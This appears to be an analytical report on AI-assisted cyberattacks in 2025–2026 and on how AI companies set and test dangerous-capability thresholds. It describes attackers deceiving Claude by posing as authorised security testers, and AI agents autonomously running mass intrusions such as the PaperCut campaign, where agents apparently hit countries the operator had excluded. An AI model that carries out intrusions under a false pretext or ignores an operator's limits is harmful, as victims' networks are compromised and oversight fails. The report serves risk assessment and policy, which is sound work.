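In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The attackers had presented the work to Claude as authorised security testing. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing exploits and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and made a few key decisions, such as when to move from scouting to attack. Only a handful of the break-ins succeeded, partly because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. That number of victims would be too small to show up in any national total.

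Six months later, Google announced the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The tool's developer had written the code with a mistaken assumption about trust. Conventional scanners tend to miss such errors because the program appears to work correctly, but language models can often infer what the developer intended. The criminals planned to attack many victims at once, but the exploit probably did little damage. Their own mistakes probably spoiled it, and the tool's maker patched the flaw after Google reported it.

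On 22 June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, warned that advanced AI would probably increase cyber risk over the coming months. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) notes that AI was already making intrusions more efficient. But the warning was a forecast and gave no evidence that attacks had jumped.

In a campaign that the security company Palo Alto Networks described on 30 July, the human operator did even less than the spies Anthropic had reported. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* says the operator sent the agent a single instruction over Telegram. The agent gave up on its first target after finding only 84 copies online, probably none of them exploitable. It then compared ten product families and chose a new target with a popular published exploit. According to Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks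 team that investigated, the agent mainly used a DeepSeek model and tried exploits downloaded from the internet. The case is good evidence that agents can run a campaign unsupervised, but weaker evidence of harm, since many of the attempted exploits may have failed.

AI agents have also taken part in ransomware attacks. Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* describes one that began with an exposed system whose owner hadn't installed an available patch. As in the July campaign, the attackers relied on a weakness that was already public.

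### The PaperCut campaign

The first of these campaigns with a large documented number of victims began on 31 August. It exploited two flaws in PaperCut, printer-management software used by many schools and universities. Together, the flaws let a stranger run commands on the server without a password. The maker had released emergency patches four days earlier, on 27 August, when other attackers were already using the flaws, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*.

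Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* reconstructs the campaign from files the attacker left on an open web server. With AI help, the attacker compared patched and unpatched versions of PaperCut, reproduced the attack in a private test network and built a tool to find vulnerable servers. The AI kept notes on finished work, obstacles and next steps so a later session could continue where the last one stopped.

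GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* reports that the attacker, probably a Russian speaker, went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in just under four hours. Two hours later the attacker had full control of a victim's network. Once the full campaign was running, it compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The attacker used hundreds of agents, which ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but used a DeepSeek model and none of OpenAI's own.

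The table combines Blackpoint Cyber's figures (the first two rows) with GreyNoise's.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Internet addresses on the largest target list | 4,107 |
| Targets in the first full run, 1 September | 517 |
| Servers compromised | At least 440, at 395 identified organisations |
| Compromised servers where the attacker collected credentials | 280 |
| Compromised servers where the attacker took system or network secrets | 147 |
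| Organisations whose whole network the attacker controlled | 12 |

Only about 3% of the identified organisations lost control of their whole network. The attacker hadn't yet followed up on many of the break-ins, so the remaining cases can't all be counted as failures by the agents. Where the agents took full control, they needed between five minutes and two hours 24 minutes.

Retries contributed to the campaign's reach. The attacker's software could work on 200 targets at once and retry unfinished ones up to 100 times. One file listed 291 failures by cause, so the next attempt could use a different method. In 161 cases the attack reached its last step but produced no output, and in 60 it could run commands but couldn't create an administrator account. In most of the others, the server rejected a change to its settings.

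A person still directed the work, requesting particular tools, interrupting a long scan and deciding which countries to avoid. GreyNoise's table lists 20 victims in countries on the operator's 28-country exclusion list, and GreyNoise concluded that the agents had disobeyed. But 16 of those victims were in Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, and Blackpoint Cyber found a later instruction to keep those four countries out of new target lists. The agents may have attacked some of these victims before they received that instruction.

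Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI mainly saved human effort and did not produce a new technique. The number of victims isn't unprecedented either, since the WannaCry worm hit far more systems in 2017. The new part is that one operator, possibly working alone, could develop an exploit and manage hundreds of separate break-ins within days.

The final damage is unknown. A Blackpoint Cyber analyst told The Hacker News that the methods fitted someone collecting access to networks, but the evidence didn't show whether the attacker meant to sell it (*PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances*, 2026). Earlier break-ins through PaperCut have led to extortion. If a ransomware gang buys access to one of these schools and attacks months later, the statistics may record it as an ordinary ransomware case, with no sign of AI.

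### What officials saw

Official accounts changed during the autumn. On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That was still the position on 3 November, when Martin wrote about the NCSC's annual report. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a "marked rise" since September.

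These statements are compatible because they concern different things. The first two compare attacks with the number of newly found flaws. Monthly disclosures had roughly doubled between January and August, so exploitation could have grown considerably and still lagged behind. The third is only about AI-assisted attacks, which could rise a lot without much effect on the total.

The attacks also used many weaknesses that counts of exploited vulnerabilities leave out. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, lists passwords and keys that developers had accidentally published with their code, default passwords, missing login checks and badly configured systems. A company's leaked password has no CVE number, so an attack that uses it can't appear in CISA's KEV catalogue or in time-to-exploit figures. If attackers mostly use AI to find such mistakes, harm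 could jump without these statistics rising.

The NCSC found that some attacks had caused downtime and others had given attackers a foothold for later use. Victims came from several sectors. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, names Artex as the attack framework drawing the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Neither Martin nor Faisal gives a figure for the rise, so "marked" could describe an increase from five cases to 20 or from 500 to 2,000.

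*Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) also describes the patch-exploiting framework that Google reported in November. The framework needed less human help than the PaperCut agents, whose operator gave instructions throughout, though people presumably still had to build and start it. Its discovery is little evidence of how much damage attackers have done with such tools.

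### Better models or easier access

The NCSC attributes the autumn rise to attack frameworks, originally meant for authorised security testing, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets software use a company's model, and the resellers sell that access to people who couldn't or wouldn't get it legitimately.

This explanation is more consistent with an access event, in which an existing ability suddenly reaches many more people, than with a jump in the best models' ability. Such a jump would probably have helped attackers with access to the newest models first, and made some previously impossible attacks possible, but the NCSC saw attackers exploit familiar weaknesses with common tools. An agent with a framework tried more possibilities than a person, learned from error messages immediately and cost little to run. The PaperCut and Telegram campaigns had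 also relied on DeepSeek models.

The timing of the frontier results supports this interpretation. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in tests with their safeguards switched off, and ordinary attackers couldn't switch those safeguards off. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. The autumn's figures would therefore not yet include most of the harm this ability could cause.

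In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC also called it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would give more states and criminals the means to break into networks. CrowdStrike, another security company, was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegated decisions to AI agents, according to Faisal. When many groups adopt the same method at about the same time, the cause is probably something they can all obtain.

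Better open models probably contributed too. A framework is little use if its model loses track of the attack after a few steps, and AISI found that open-weight models in mid-2026 still stalled on long attack chains. Some of those models may have become just reliable enough for the frameworks to work on poorly defended targets. Researchers could check this by running an autumn framework with an open model from the spring. The spread of the software mattered most if the older model did almost as well as newer ones, but the rise required better models if the older one mostly failed.

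Resellers make the cause harder to identify, because an attacker who buys access from one may be using a recent closed model. But the model's safeguards may still block some of the attacker's work, and the developer can close the reseller's accounts.

### What measures of damage can show

Common measures of damage mostly include attacks whether or not the attackers used AI, so they are better than counts of AI-assisted attacks for judging whether total harm has jumped. Each damage measure still has weaknesses.

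| Measure | What could create a false jump | What could hide a real jump |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom payments | A few very large payments | More victims refuse to pay |
| Victims named on gangs' websites | Gangs repeat old names or invent new ones | Gangs don't name victims who pay quickly |
| Insurance claims | More organisations buy insurance | Many small organisations have none |
| Losses reported to police | A new duty to report | Fraud makes up most of the total |
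| Serious incidents handled by a government agency | A wider definition of "serious" | Thousands of small attacks stay below the limit |

The measures can also move in opposite directions. In 2024, ransom payments traced by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis fell by about 35%, from $1.25 billion to $814 million, while losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre rose by a third, from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion. The FBI's total includes investment scams and many other frauds that involve no hacking. If annual losses from one type of hacking doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion, the total would grow by only 6%.

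Falling ransom payments don't prove that attacks do less damage. A hospital that restores its files from backups pays no ransom but may still cancel operations for weeks. Insurance claims can capture some of these costs, but to show a trend, insurers would need to publish claims per thousand policies, because the total also rises when they sell more policies. Even that rate can fall without a drop in attacks if insurers start to require better security from their customers.

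Britain's count of serious incidents rose sharply before the 2026 campaigns. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, more than double the previous year's count, according to CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report*. Of these, 18 were "highly significant". The Independent's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK after record surge* puts the rise in that category at 50%, which implies 12 the year before. By then, Anthropic had not yet reported its espionage case, and none of the AI campaigns described above had hit large numbers of victims. Serious incidents can evidently double within a year without autonomous AI agents as the main cause.

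RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports more than 200 incidents in the year to May 2026 that affected critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it. The earlier count of 204 covers a different set of victims, so the similar totals don't show that attacks have levelled off. The NCSC's latest yearly review covers the 12 months to 31 August 2026, which ends just before the reported rise. The FBI normally publishes each year's losses the following spring.

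### How labels and delays distort the record

The number of attacks that investigators label as AI-assisted is roughly

labelled attacks = T × a × d

where T is the total number of attacks, a is the share that used AI, and d is the probability that investigators recognise the AI's part. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a month, 5% of them use AI, and investigators recognise one in five of those. They label ten attacks. If the AI share then rises to 20% and investigators learn to recognise 60% of the cases, they label 120. The count has grown 12-fold, although the total is still 1,000.

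Both changes may have happened in 2026. Criminals who already attacked weak passwords with ordinary scripts can switch to an agent, which raises *a* without adding a victim. According to the NCSC, the frameworks also generate a lot of traffic and touch everything they find, which makes attacks easier to detect. Naming Artex publicly gives investigators something to look for and may raise *d* further.

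Google concluded that AI had helped to write the May zero-day partly because the code contained an invented severity score, detailed help menus and textbook formatting, all of which an attacker could easily remove. In the PaperCut and Telegram cases, investigators learned the details because files on the attackers' machines were open to anyone. More careful attackers may be running similar campaigns unnoticed, so the known cases are probably not typical.

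Loose definitions can inflate the count as well. Google's May report also covered the theft of passwords and keys through LiteLLM, widely used software that connects programs to AI models. The attack reached victims' systems through AI software, but that doesn't mean that AI carried it out. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real systems during security tests, as Martin reported in September, but no criminal was behind those intrusions. A count meant to measure misuse should leave out both kinds of case.

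Opinion surveys are even less reliable for this purpose. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) found that 87% of security professionals said they were seeing more AI-driven threats. Darktrace, which sells security products, published the survey in April, five months before the rise that the NCSC reported. The respondents may have noticed a real change early or read more about AI.

According to Rapid7, 8% of third-quarter threat reports involved AI, which helps to limit estimates of how many attacks AI could have added by then. If those reports are representative of attacks in general, and none of the AI-assisted attacks would have happened without AI, AI raised the number of attacks by about 9%. If the true share was three times as high because investigators missed most cases, the increase would be about 32%. Either increase would be serious, but much smaller than if attacks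 had suddenly multiplied. However, the quarter ended in September, so it includes only the first month of the rise.

Reporting delays can make a sudden jump in attacks look gradual. Suppose that the daily number of break-ins doubles overnight on 1 September, and that organisations report them after 60 days on average, with exponentially distributed delays. Daily reports would be up by 39% at the end of September, 64% at the end of October and 78% at the end of November. An analyst who dated attacks by when they were reported would see a gradual rise over three months instead of an overnight doubling.

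### What would show a real break

A useful data series would count harm from all attacks, date each attack by when the break-in happened, and follow the same group of organisations throughout. It would record days of downtime and money lost as well as the number of victims. An insurer with a stable set of customers could produce one, as could a government that required hospitals and councils to report every serious incident. Sensors like GreyNoise's could add a count of attempted attacks, provided the number and type of sensors stayed the same.

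A large jump would show up in such a series sooner than a small one. The 204 serious British incidents in the year to August 2025 average 17 a month. If incidents are independent and the average stays constant, the standard deviation of the monthly count is about √17, or roughly four incidents. A sudden doubling to 34 would be obvious within a month. A 20% rise would take about six months to push the total two standard deviations above what the old average predicts. Real incidents often come in clusters, because many attackers use the same flaw at once, so smaller changes would take longer to confirm.

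Existing growth could also explain a rise in serious incidents. If they kept doubling every year, they would increase by 19% every three months, so an increase of that size between September and November 2026 would be weak evidence of an AI-driven jump.

Comparing groups of organisations could help identify the cause. If cheap agents are responsible, attacks should rise most among organisations with exposed passwords and badly configured systems, and much less among well-maintained ones of the same size. A new ability to find zero-days should hurt even organisations that patch promptly. A similar rise in both groups, starting soon after a model's release, would be much stronger evidence of a capability jump than anything recorded by early December 2026.

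The autumn evidence most clearly shows a rise in N, the number of attempts in the formula H = N × P × h. The PaperCut case shows that agents can also succeed hundreds of times, but the attacker had fully taken over only 12 organisations when GreyNoise last checked. The average damage per success, h, could still rise if the attacker uses or sells the other footholds, so total damage may have started to rise before most victims know what they have lost.

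## How dangerous-capability thresholds are set

Damage from hacking can take months to appear in statistics, so a company that waited for those statistics before restricting a model would act too late. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies agreed to state in advance what level of risk they would treat as intolerable without further safeguards. Most do this with capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues report that METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in 2025.

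### What the companies have written down

The table summarises the cyber thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

| Company and policy | Cyber threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Ability |
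| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Ability |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Added harm |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | – |

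Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If the model has Critical capability, the company must also have safeguards in place during development.

OpenAI began planning as though every new model might reach the High threshold after its models' scores on capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, would reach Critical. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected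 browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

Anthropic has moved the other way, dropping its cyber category from the February 2026 version of its policy. An earlier version described models that could greatly enhance or automate destructive cyberattacks, but left the exact threshold and safeguards for later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, but none for cyber. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, another Anthropic document sorts AI-enabled attacks into risk tiers but doesn't explicitly link the tiers to thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has tiers for cyber offence.

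A company can restrict a model without a formal threshold. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, but it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI did have one, and in April 2026 it classed GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and released it to the public.

A written threshold lets outsiders check whether the company kept to it. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for falling short of a common standard. A company that has promised nothing about cyber thresholds therefore has fewer commitments it can be penalised for breaking.

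### Ability and added harm

A model can cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. For example, a model that can carry out a whole ransomware attack on a reasonably well-protected company meets OpenAI's definition, whatever criminals do with it. But if gangs already have more break-ins than they can turn into money, they may attack no more companies than before. The model would then add little harm, so it would not cross Google DeepMind's threshold. A tester could not tell from the model's results alone whether gangs were in this position.

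A model can also increase harm without automating an attack. If it only wrote more persuasive messages for millions of fraud attempts, it might cause large losses and still fall below the High threshold.

Thresholds for added harm also depend on what the company compares the model with. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, so the tenth model with a dangerous ability can cross the threshold just as the first did. If each developer instead compared its model with those already on sale, only the first would seem to add much harm. Later developers could all truthfully report a small increase, even if the models together did great damage. OpenAI's framework takes other developers' behaviour into account through what it calls "marginal risk".

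Some companies define thresholds by both ability and harm. Meta starts from an outcome, such as the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network, then describes how an attack would get there and what abilities it would need. The AI company Magic set one of its thresholds at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days. In RAND's pre-AI data, finding a flaw took about a month, so Magic's threshold would be the cost of roughly two working days. Such a number is easier to check against evidence than a phrase like "sufficient uplift", although Magic would still have to explain why it chose ten and not five.

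### Putting a price on added harm

Anterola and colleagues propose translating all these thresholds into expected harm per year. They apply the formula H = N × P × h to ten types of attack, subtract the harm expected without AI, add up the differences and multiply by their access multiplier s, which is 1 for public access:

added harm = s × Σ (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it.

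Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of $500 billion a year, which is Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti's estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defence but excludes stolen intellectual property and reputational damage. Anterola and colleagues then chose their own figures for dividing the $500 billion among the ten types of attack.

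Ransomware attacks on large companies show how the calculation works. The baseline assumes 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. With public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the researchers assume 10% more attempts. They give these a 60% chance of success, because the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs. The addition is

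5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

Doing the same for all ten types gives a total of $67.9 billion a year. Almost three-quarters of that comes from phishing, simple malware and other common crimes, not from sophisticated break-ins. The next table shows how the total changes with access and the baseline.

| Who can use the model | Added harm, $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
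|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| The public, through the developer's service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

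The researchers compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The exposure limit given earlier, about 1.5% of the public level, is $1 billion divided by $67.9 billion. In the table, vetted access easily meets that limit, but only because the researchers assumed it would cut exposure to between 0.1% and 9%, depending on the attacker's skill. Auditors would have to measure how often impostors pass the identity checks, how often users bypass the safeguards, and how well the company protects the model's weights.

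Most of the other inputs are also the researchers' own estimates. The researchers firmly endorse only one result, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year across the whole range of baselines.

Even that comparison is imperfect, because SB 53's benchmark is a single event that causes more than $1 billion in damage, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total that comes mostly from huge numbers of small crimes. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and use the benchmark only as a rough guide to scale.

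Their inputs give a very different result for single incidents. Only two of the ten types, attacks on critical infrastructure and strategic attacks on a whole country, average more than $1 billion per success. By the researchers' figures, public access would add one such success about every 380 years. It would also add a successful supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through a supplier's software or service, about every three years. These attacks average $500 million per success, so some could exceed the benchmark.

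Other assumptions could move the total a long way in either direction:

- The calculation applies the new success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing attackers also achieved them in the six types where AI raises the success rate, the total would be about $164 billion, and exposure would have to fall to about 0.6%.
- The calculation assumes AI gives defenders no help. If defensive AI prevented half the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.
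- The 60% success rate comes from a range that nobody was defending. Multiplying the researchers' estimates for the separate stages of a similar attack gives 8.4%. That would cut the contribution from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

The method is useful mainly because it makes these assumptions explicit, so someone who disagrees with the result can point to the number they would change.

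### Updating an estimate as evidence arrives

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes estimating the risk with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. When analysts observe one event, they recalculate the probabilities of the others. A company can then estimate risk from both test results and evidence from real attacks, and set its threshold at a chosen level of that risk.

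Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into defended company networks. If it can, they put the chance of severe damage within a year at 40% with public access and 8% with access limited to vetted users. If it can't, they put the chance at 5% with either kind of access.

The model then completes an undefended cyber range. The analysts had put the probability of this at 90% if the model had the ability and 30% if it didn't, so the result is three times as likely if the model has the ability. The odds that it does rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. Next, a live security team stops the model in another test. That result is three times as likely if the model lacks the ability, so the odds fall back to 1:4.

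| Evidence so far | Chance that the model has the ability | Risk with public access | Risk with vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 12% | 5.6% |
| It completes the undefended range | 43% | 20% | 6.3% |
| Live defenders then stop it | 20% | 12% | 5.6% |

If the company's limit were 15%, it could not release the model publicly after the range result, but could give vetted users access throughout. It could reconsider public release after the test with live defenders.

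This example treats the two results as independent evidence. If a model passed three nearly identical ranges, multiplying the odds by three each time would count much of the same evidence repeatedly. The probabilities may also be guesses, so the result can look more precise than it is, as in the expected-harm method. The white paper's case study is phishing, which has a long record of attacks, but analysts have much less evidence about autonomous break-ins at well-defended companies.

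### Objections to fixed lines

Critics call fixed thresholds arbitrary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written soon after OpenAI published its 2025 levels, objects that the High level is vague and depends on "automating", although AI might help human hackers enormously before it automates anything. It also says the Critical level sounds extremely high. Astra reached that level less than 17 months after its publication, so even a very high threshold left little time to prepare.

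Supporters can reply that a somewhat arbitrary threshold is still useful if everyone knows what it is. Anterola and colleagues suggest that every company should, at a minimum, need stronger safeguards as soon as its model can complete the test The Last Ones at all. They prefer this to a success rate such as 5%, which someone would have to justify. But the choice of test and token budget is partly arbitrary too, because a model that never finishes with 100 million tokens might finish with more. They therefore want to fix the budget in advance and add higher thresholds for models that find flaws by themselves or break into well-protected networks.

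A company can also act before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and 25 days later it concluded that Astra had. In the meantime, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Acting early makes the exact position of the threshold less important, but it also delays models that turn out to be below it.

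Another objection is that the danger depends on defenders and on who has access, as well as on the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. If that is right, the same ability could become more dangerous after the window closes, and a fixed capability threshold would not reflect the change.

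However, a company can test a model's ability before release, while the world's defences keep changing afterwards, when open weights can no longer be recalled. Companies can use ability to trigger a review, and consider access and safeguards within it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this with Astra. OpenAI found that the model had crossed the Critical line, judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, and released it on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced hacking work.

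The company decides whether its own safeguards are good enough, which is the weakness of this arrangement. The critic of the 2025 framework complained that the level of assurance required was very unclear, and Astra's release did not clarify it. Outside auditors could make the judgement more credible if they had access to the evidence.

Companies may also redefine a threshold when they reach it, because keeping to it can delay a valuable product. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework, eleven days after saying it could not rule out the Critical level. By late September, it was treating safety cases (structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough) as a long-term aim. It was still working on a framework for them, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

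Most of the changes OpenAI had described by then were stricter, although the timing could look suspicious. It had paused some training for two weeks, strengthened the isolation of its research systems, and introduced monitoring that increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20%. It also applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra instead of replacing it first.

A company may have good reason to change a threshold. In April, Anthropic wrote that many models already crossed its upper threshold for biological weapons if read literally, but that this reading didn't match the risks it was worried about. It said it would probably revise the text, and the August report lists an updated threshold. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company is correcting bad wording or loosening an inconvenient rule. Companies could help by publishing a model's results under both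 the old and new definitions.

### How the shape of harm affects each method

If harm rises smoothly with ability, the exact position of a capability threshold matters little. If harm doubled every eight months, as in the earlier example, a threshold that took effect two months too late would let harm grow by only about 19%. But if many attackers lack only the same one ability, most of the rise could happen in those two months. The company would then need to set its threshold well below the point where it expects the jump, and accept that it might restrict some models unnecessarily.

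The critic of OpenAI's framework considered cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for models that run on the developer's own computers, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and the developer could then withdraw the model. This argument is good if harm rises gradually, but much weaker if the first widespread misuse involves hundreds of break-ins within days. It also doesn't apply to models with open weights.

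The calculated expected harm does not jump, because the researchers fixed the number of extra attempts in advance. They estimate that a model that never finished The Last Ones would still add $49.9 billion a year in expected harm, and one that finished 60% of its runs would add $67.9 billion. Harm therefore rises by only 36% across the point where they propose to trigger stronger safeguards. They justify the trigger by a change in what models can do and say it does not depend on the dollar estimates.

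A jump in harm would most likely come from more attempts. If attacks on large companies became profitable for many more gangs, or agents began launching them at machine speed, attempts might rise by 100% over the baseline instead of 10%. The added harm would then rise from $67.9 billion to about $230 billion with no change in the model's test results. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that attack volume could start to depend on model capabilities instead of the number of attackers. Anyone using their method to look for a threshold should therefore try a wide range of attempt numbers.

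A Bayesian network can account for a jump in harm only if its designers include that possibility. If harm rises smoothly with capability, several months without much damage are good evidence that current models are not very dangerous. But those months would be almost as quiet if a threshold lay ahead. Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that a threshold lies just ahead, and would expect a quiet year with 95% probability if it does and 97% if it doesn't. After a quiet year, they should still put the chance at almost 30%. A network built only from past incidents would probably produce lower risk estimates each year until the jump happened.

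## How to test whether a model is near a threshold

A year without serious incidents is weak evidence that no threshold lies ahead, so testers have to examine the models themselves. Average scores on a cyber range aren't enough, because they can rise while no model completes the whole attack, as they did for 20 months on The Last Ones. A better test estimates how likely a model is to complete the whole attack, early enough to add safeguards.

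### What a few runs can show

Full runs on a cyber range are slow, so testers often do only ten or so. If a model fails all n runs, its true success rate p could still be fairly high. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If its success rate were any higher, the model would have had a more than 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The table gives one-sided limits where every run had the same result and two-sided 95% intervals elsewhere.

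| Completions | True success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | Up to 45% |
| 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| 0 of 15 | Up to 18% |
| 0 of 59 | Up to 5% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 12 of 12 | At least 78% |

Claude Opus 4.5's true success rate on The Last Ones could have been as high as 45%, judging only by the five failed runs that had the full token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts, but a model that fails one run in five would do the same about 7% of the time.

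Anterola and colleagues build this uncertainty into the trigger they propose for stronger safeguards. The trigger fires if, after a number of runs fixed in advance, the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate on The Last Ones is above zero. This interval is calculated from the exact probabilities of each number of successes. They want to keep the decision from depending on a single noisy result.

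Their rule doesn't achieve this. For one success in n runs, the lower end of the interval is the value of p that solves 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which is above zero for every n. With ten runs it is 0.25%. The rule therefore only requires one completion. One completion is still good evidence, because a model that can't finish the range won't finish it by luck unless the scoring is faulty. But the chance of seeing one depends heavily on the number of runs.

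| True success rate | At least one completion in 10 runs | In 30 runs | In 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A developer that commits to five runs in advance would still miss a model with a 20% success rate about a third of the time. Fixing the number in advance prevents developers from stopping early when the results favor them, but not from choosing too few runs. A regulator could set a minimum. It could also require safeguards unless the developer shows that the success rate is below 5%, which takes 59 runs without a completion, or below 1%, which takes 299. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 59 runs would cost about $25,000, a small sum for a company that trains such models. But someone would have to defend the choice of 5%, which Anterola and colleagues wanted to avoid.

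More runs on one range don't show how the model would do on other networks. Suppose a model always breaks into a third of networks and never into the rest. Fifty-nine runs on a single range would miss the danger two-thirds of the time, while one run on each of eight different ranges would miss it 4% of the time.

### Finding the weakest step

While no run has yet completed the whole attack, the pass rate at each stage can show how close the model is to doing so. Testers count how many runs reach a stage and how many of those get past it. Few runs reach the late stages, so testers also need to start some runs there, from saved copies of the network and of the model's notes. Multiplying the pass rates gives an estimate of the chance of completing the whole attack.

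The table compares two invented models on an attack with five stages.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates, stages 1 to 5 | 95%, 90%, 10%, 80%, 70% | 54.5% at every stage |
| Chance of completing the attack | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| The same if stage 3 improves to 60% | 29% | 5.3% |
| The same if someone solves stage 3 for the model | 48% | 8.8% |

Each model would fail ten full runs in a row about 61% of the time, so counting completed runs would probably not distinguish them. But Model A lacks only one skill, which a new tool, a published exploit or a human expert might supply. Testers should publish a model's lowest pass rate on any stage, along with its chance of completing the attack if somebody helped it past that stage.

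These estimates are uncertain too. If Model A passed stage 3 in two of 20 trials, its true pass rate could be from 1% to 32%. Its chance of completing the attack would then be between 0.6% and 15%, even if testers knew the other pass rates exactly. Testers should take the saved copies from several of the model's own runs, because a cleaned-up copy would leave out earlier mistakes that make later stages harder.

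The weakest stage of an attack isn't always the one people expect. Anterola and colleagues cite a study of ransomware in which AI helped attackers most with getting in and running their code, but on The Last Ones, models struggled most with moving between machines and getting the data out. When the researchers varied the pass rates for those two stages within plausible limits, their estimated pass rate for a whole attack moved from about 5% to about 12%.

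An attacker may also have more than one way through a stage. If phishing gets an attacker into a network 30% of the time and a software flaw does so 40% of the time, at least one works 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58% of the time, assuming the two are independent. A cyber range that allows only one route makes the stage look harder than it is.

Tests should score finding flaws and exploiting them separately, because models may improve faster at one than the other. An outside analysis cited by Anterola and colleagues put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits, but the model's advantage at finding flaws on a fixed budget was less clear.

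### Budget, tools and safeguards

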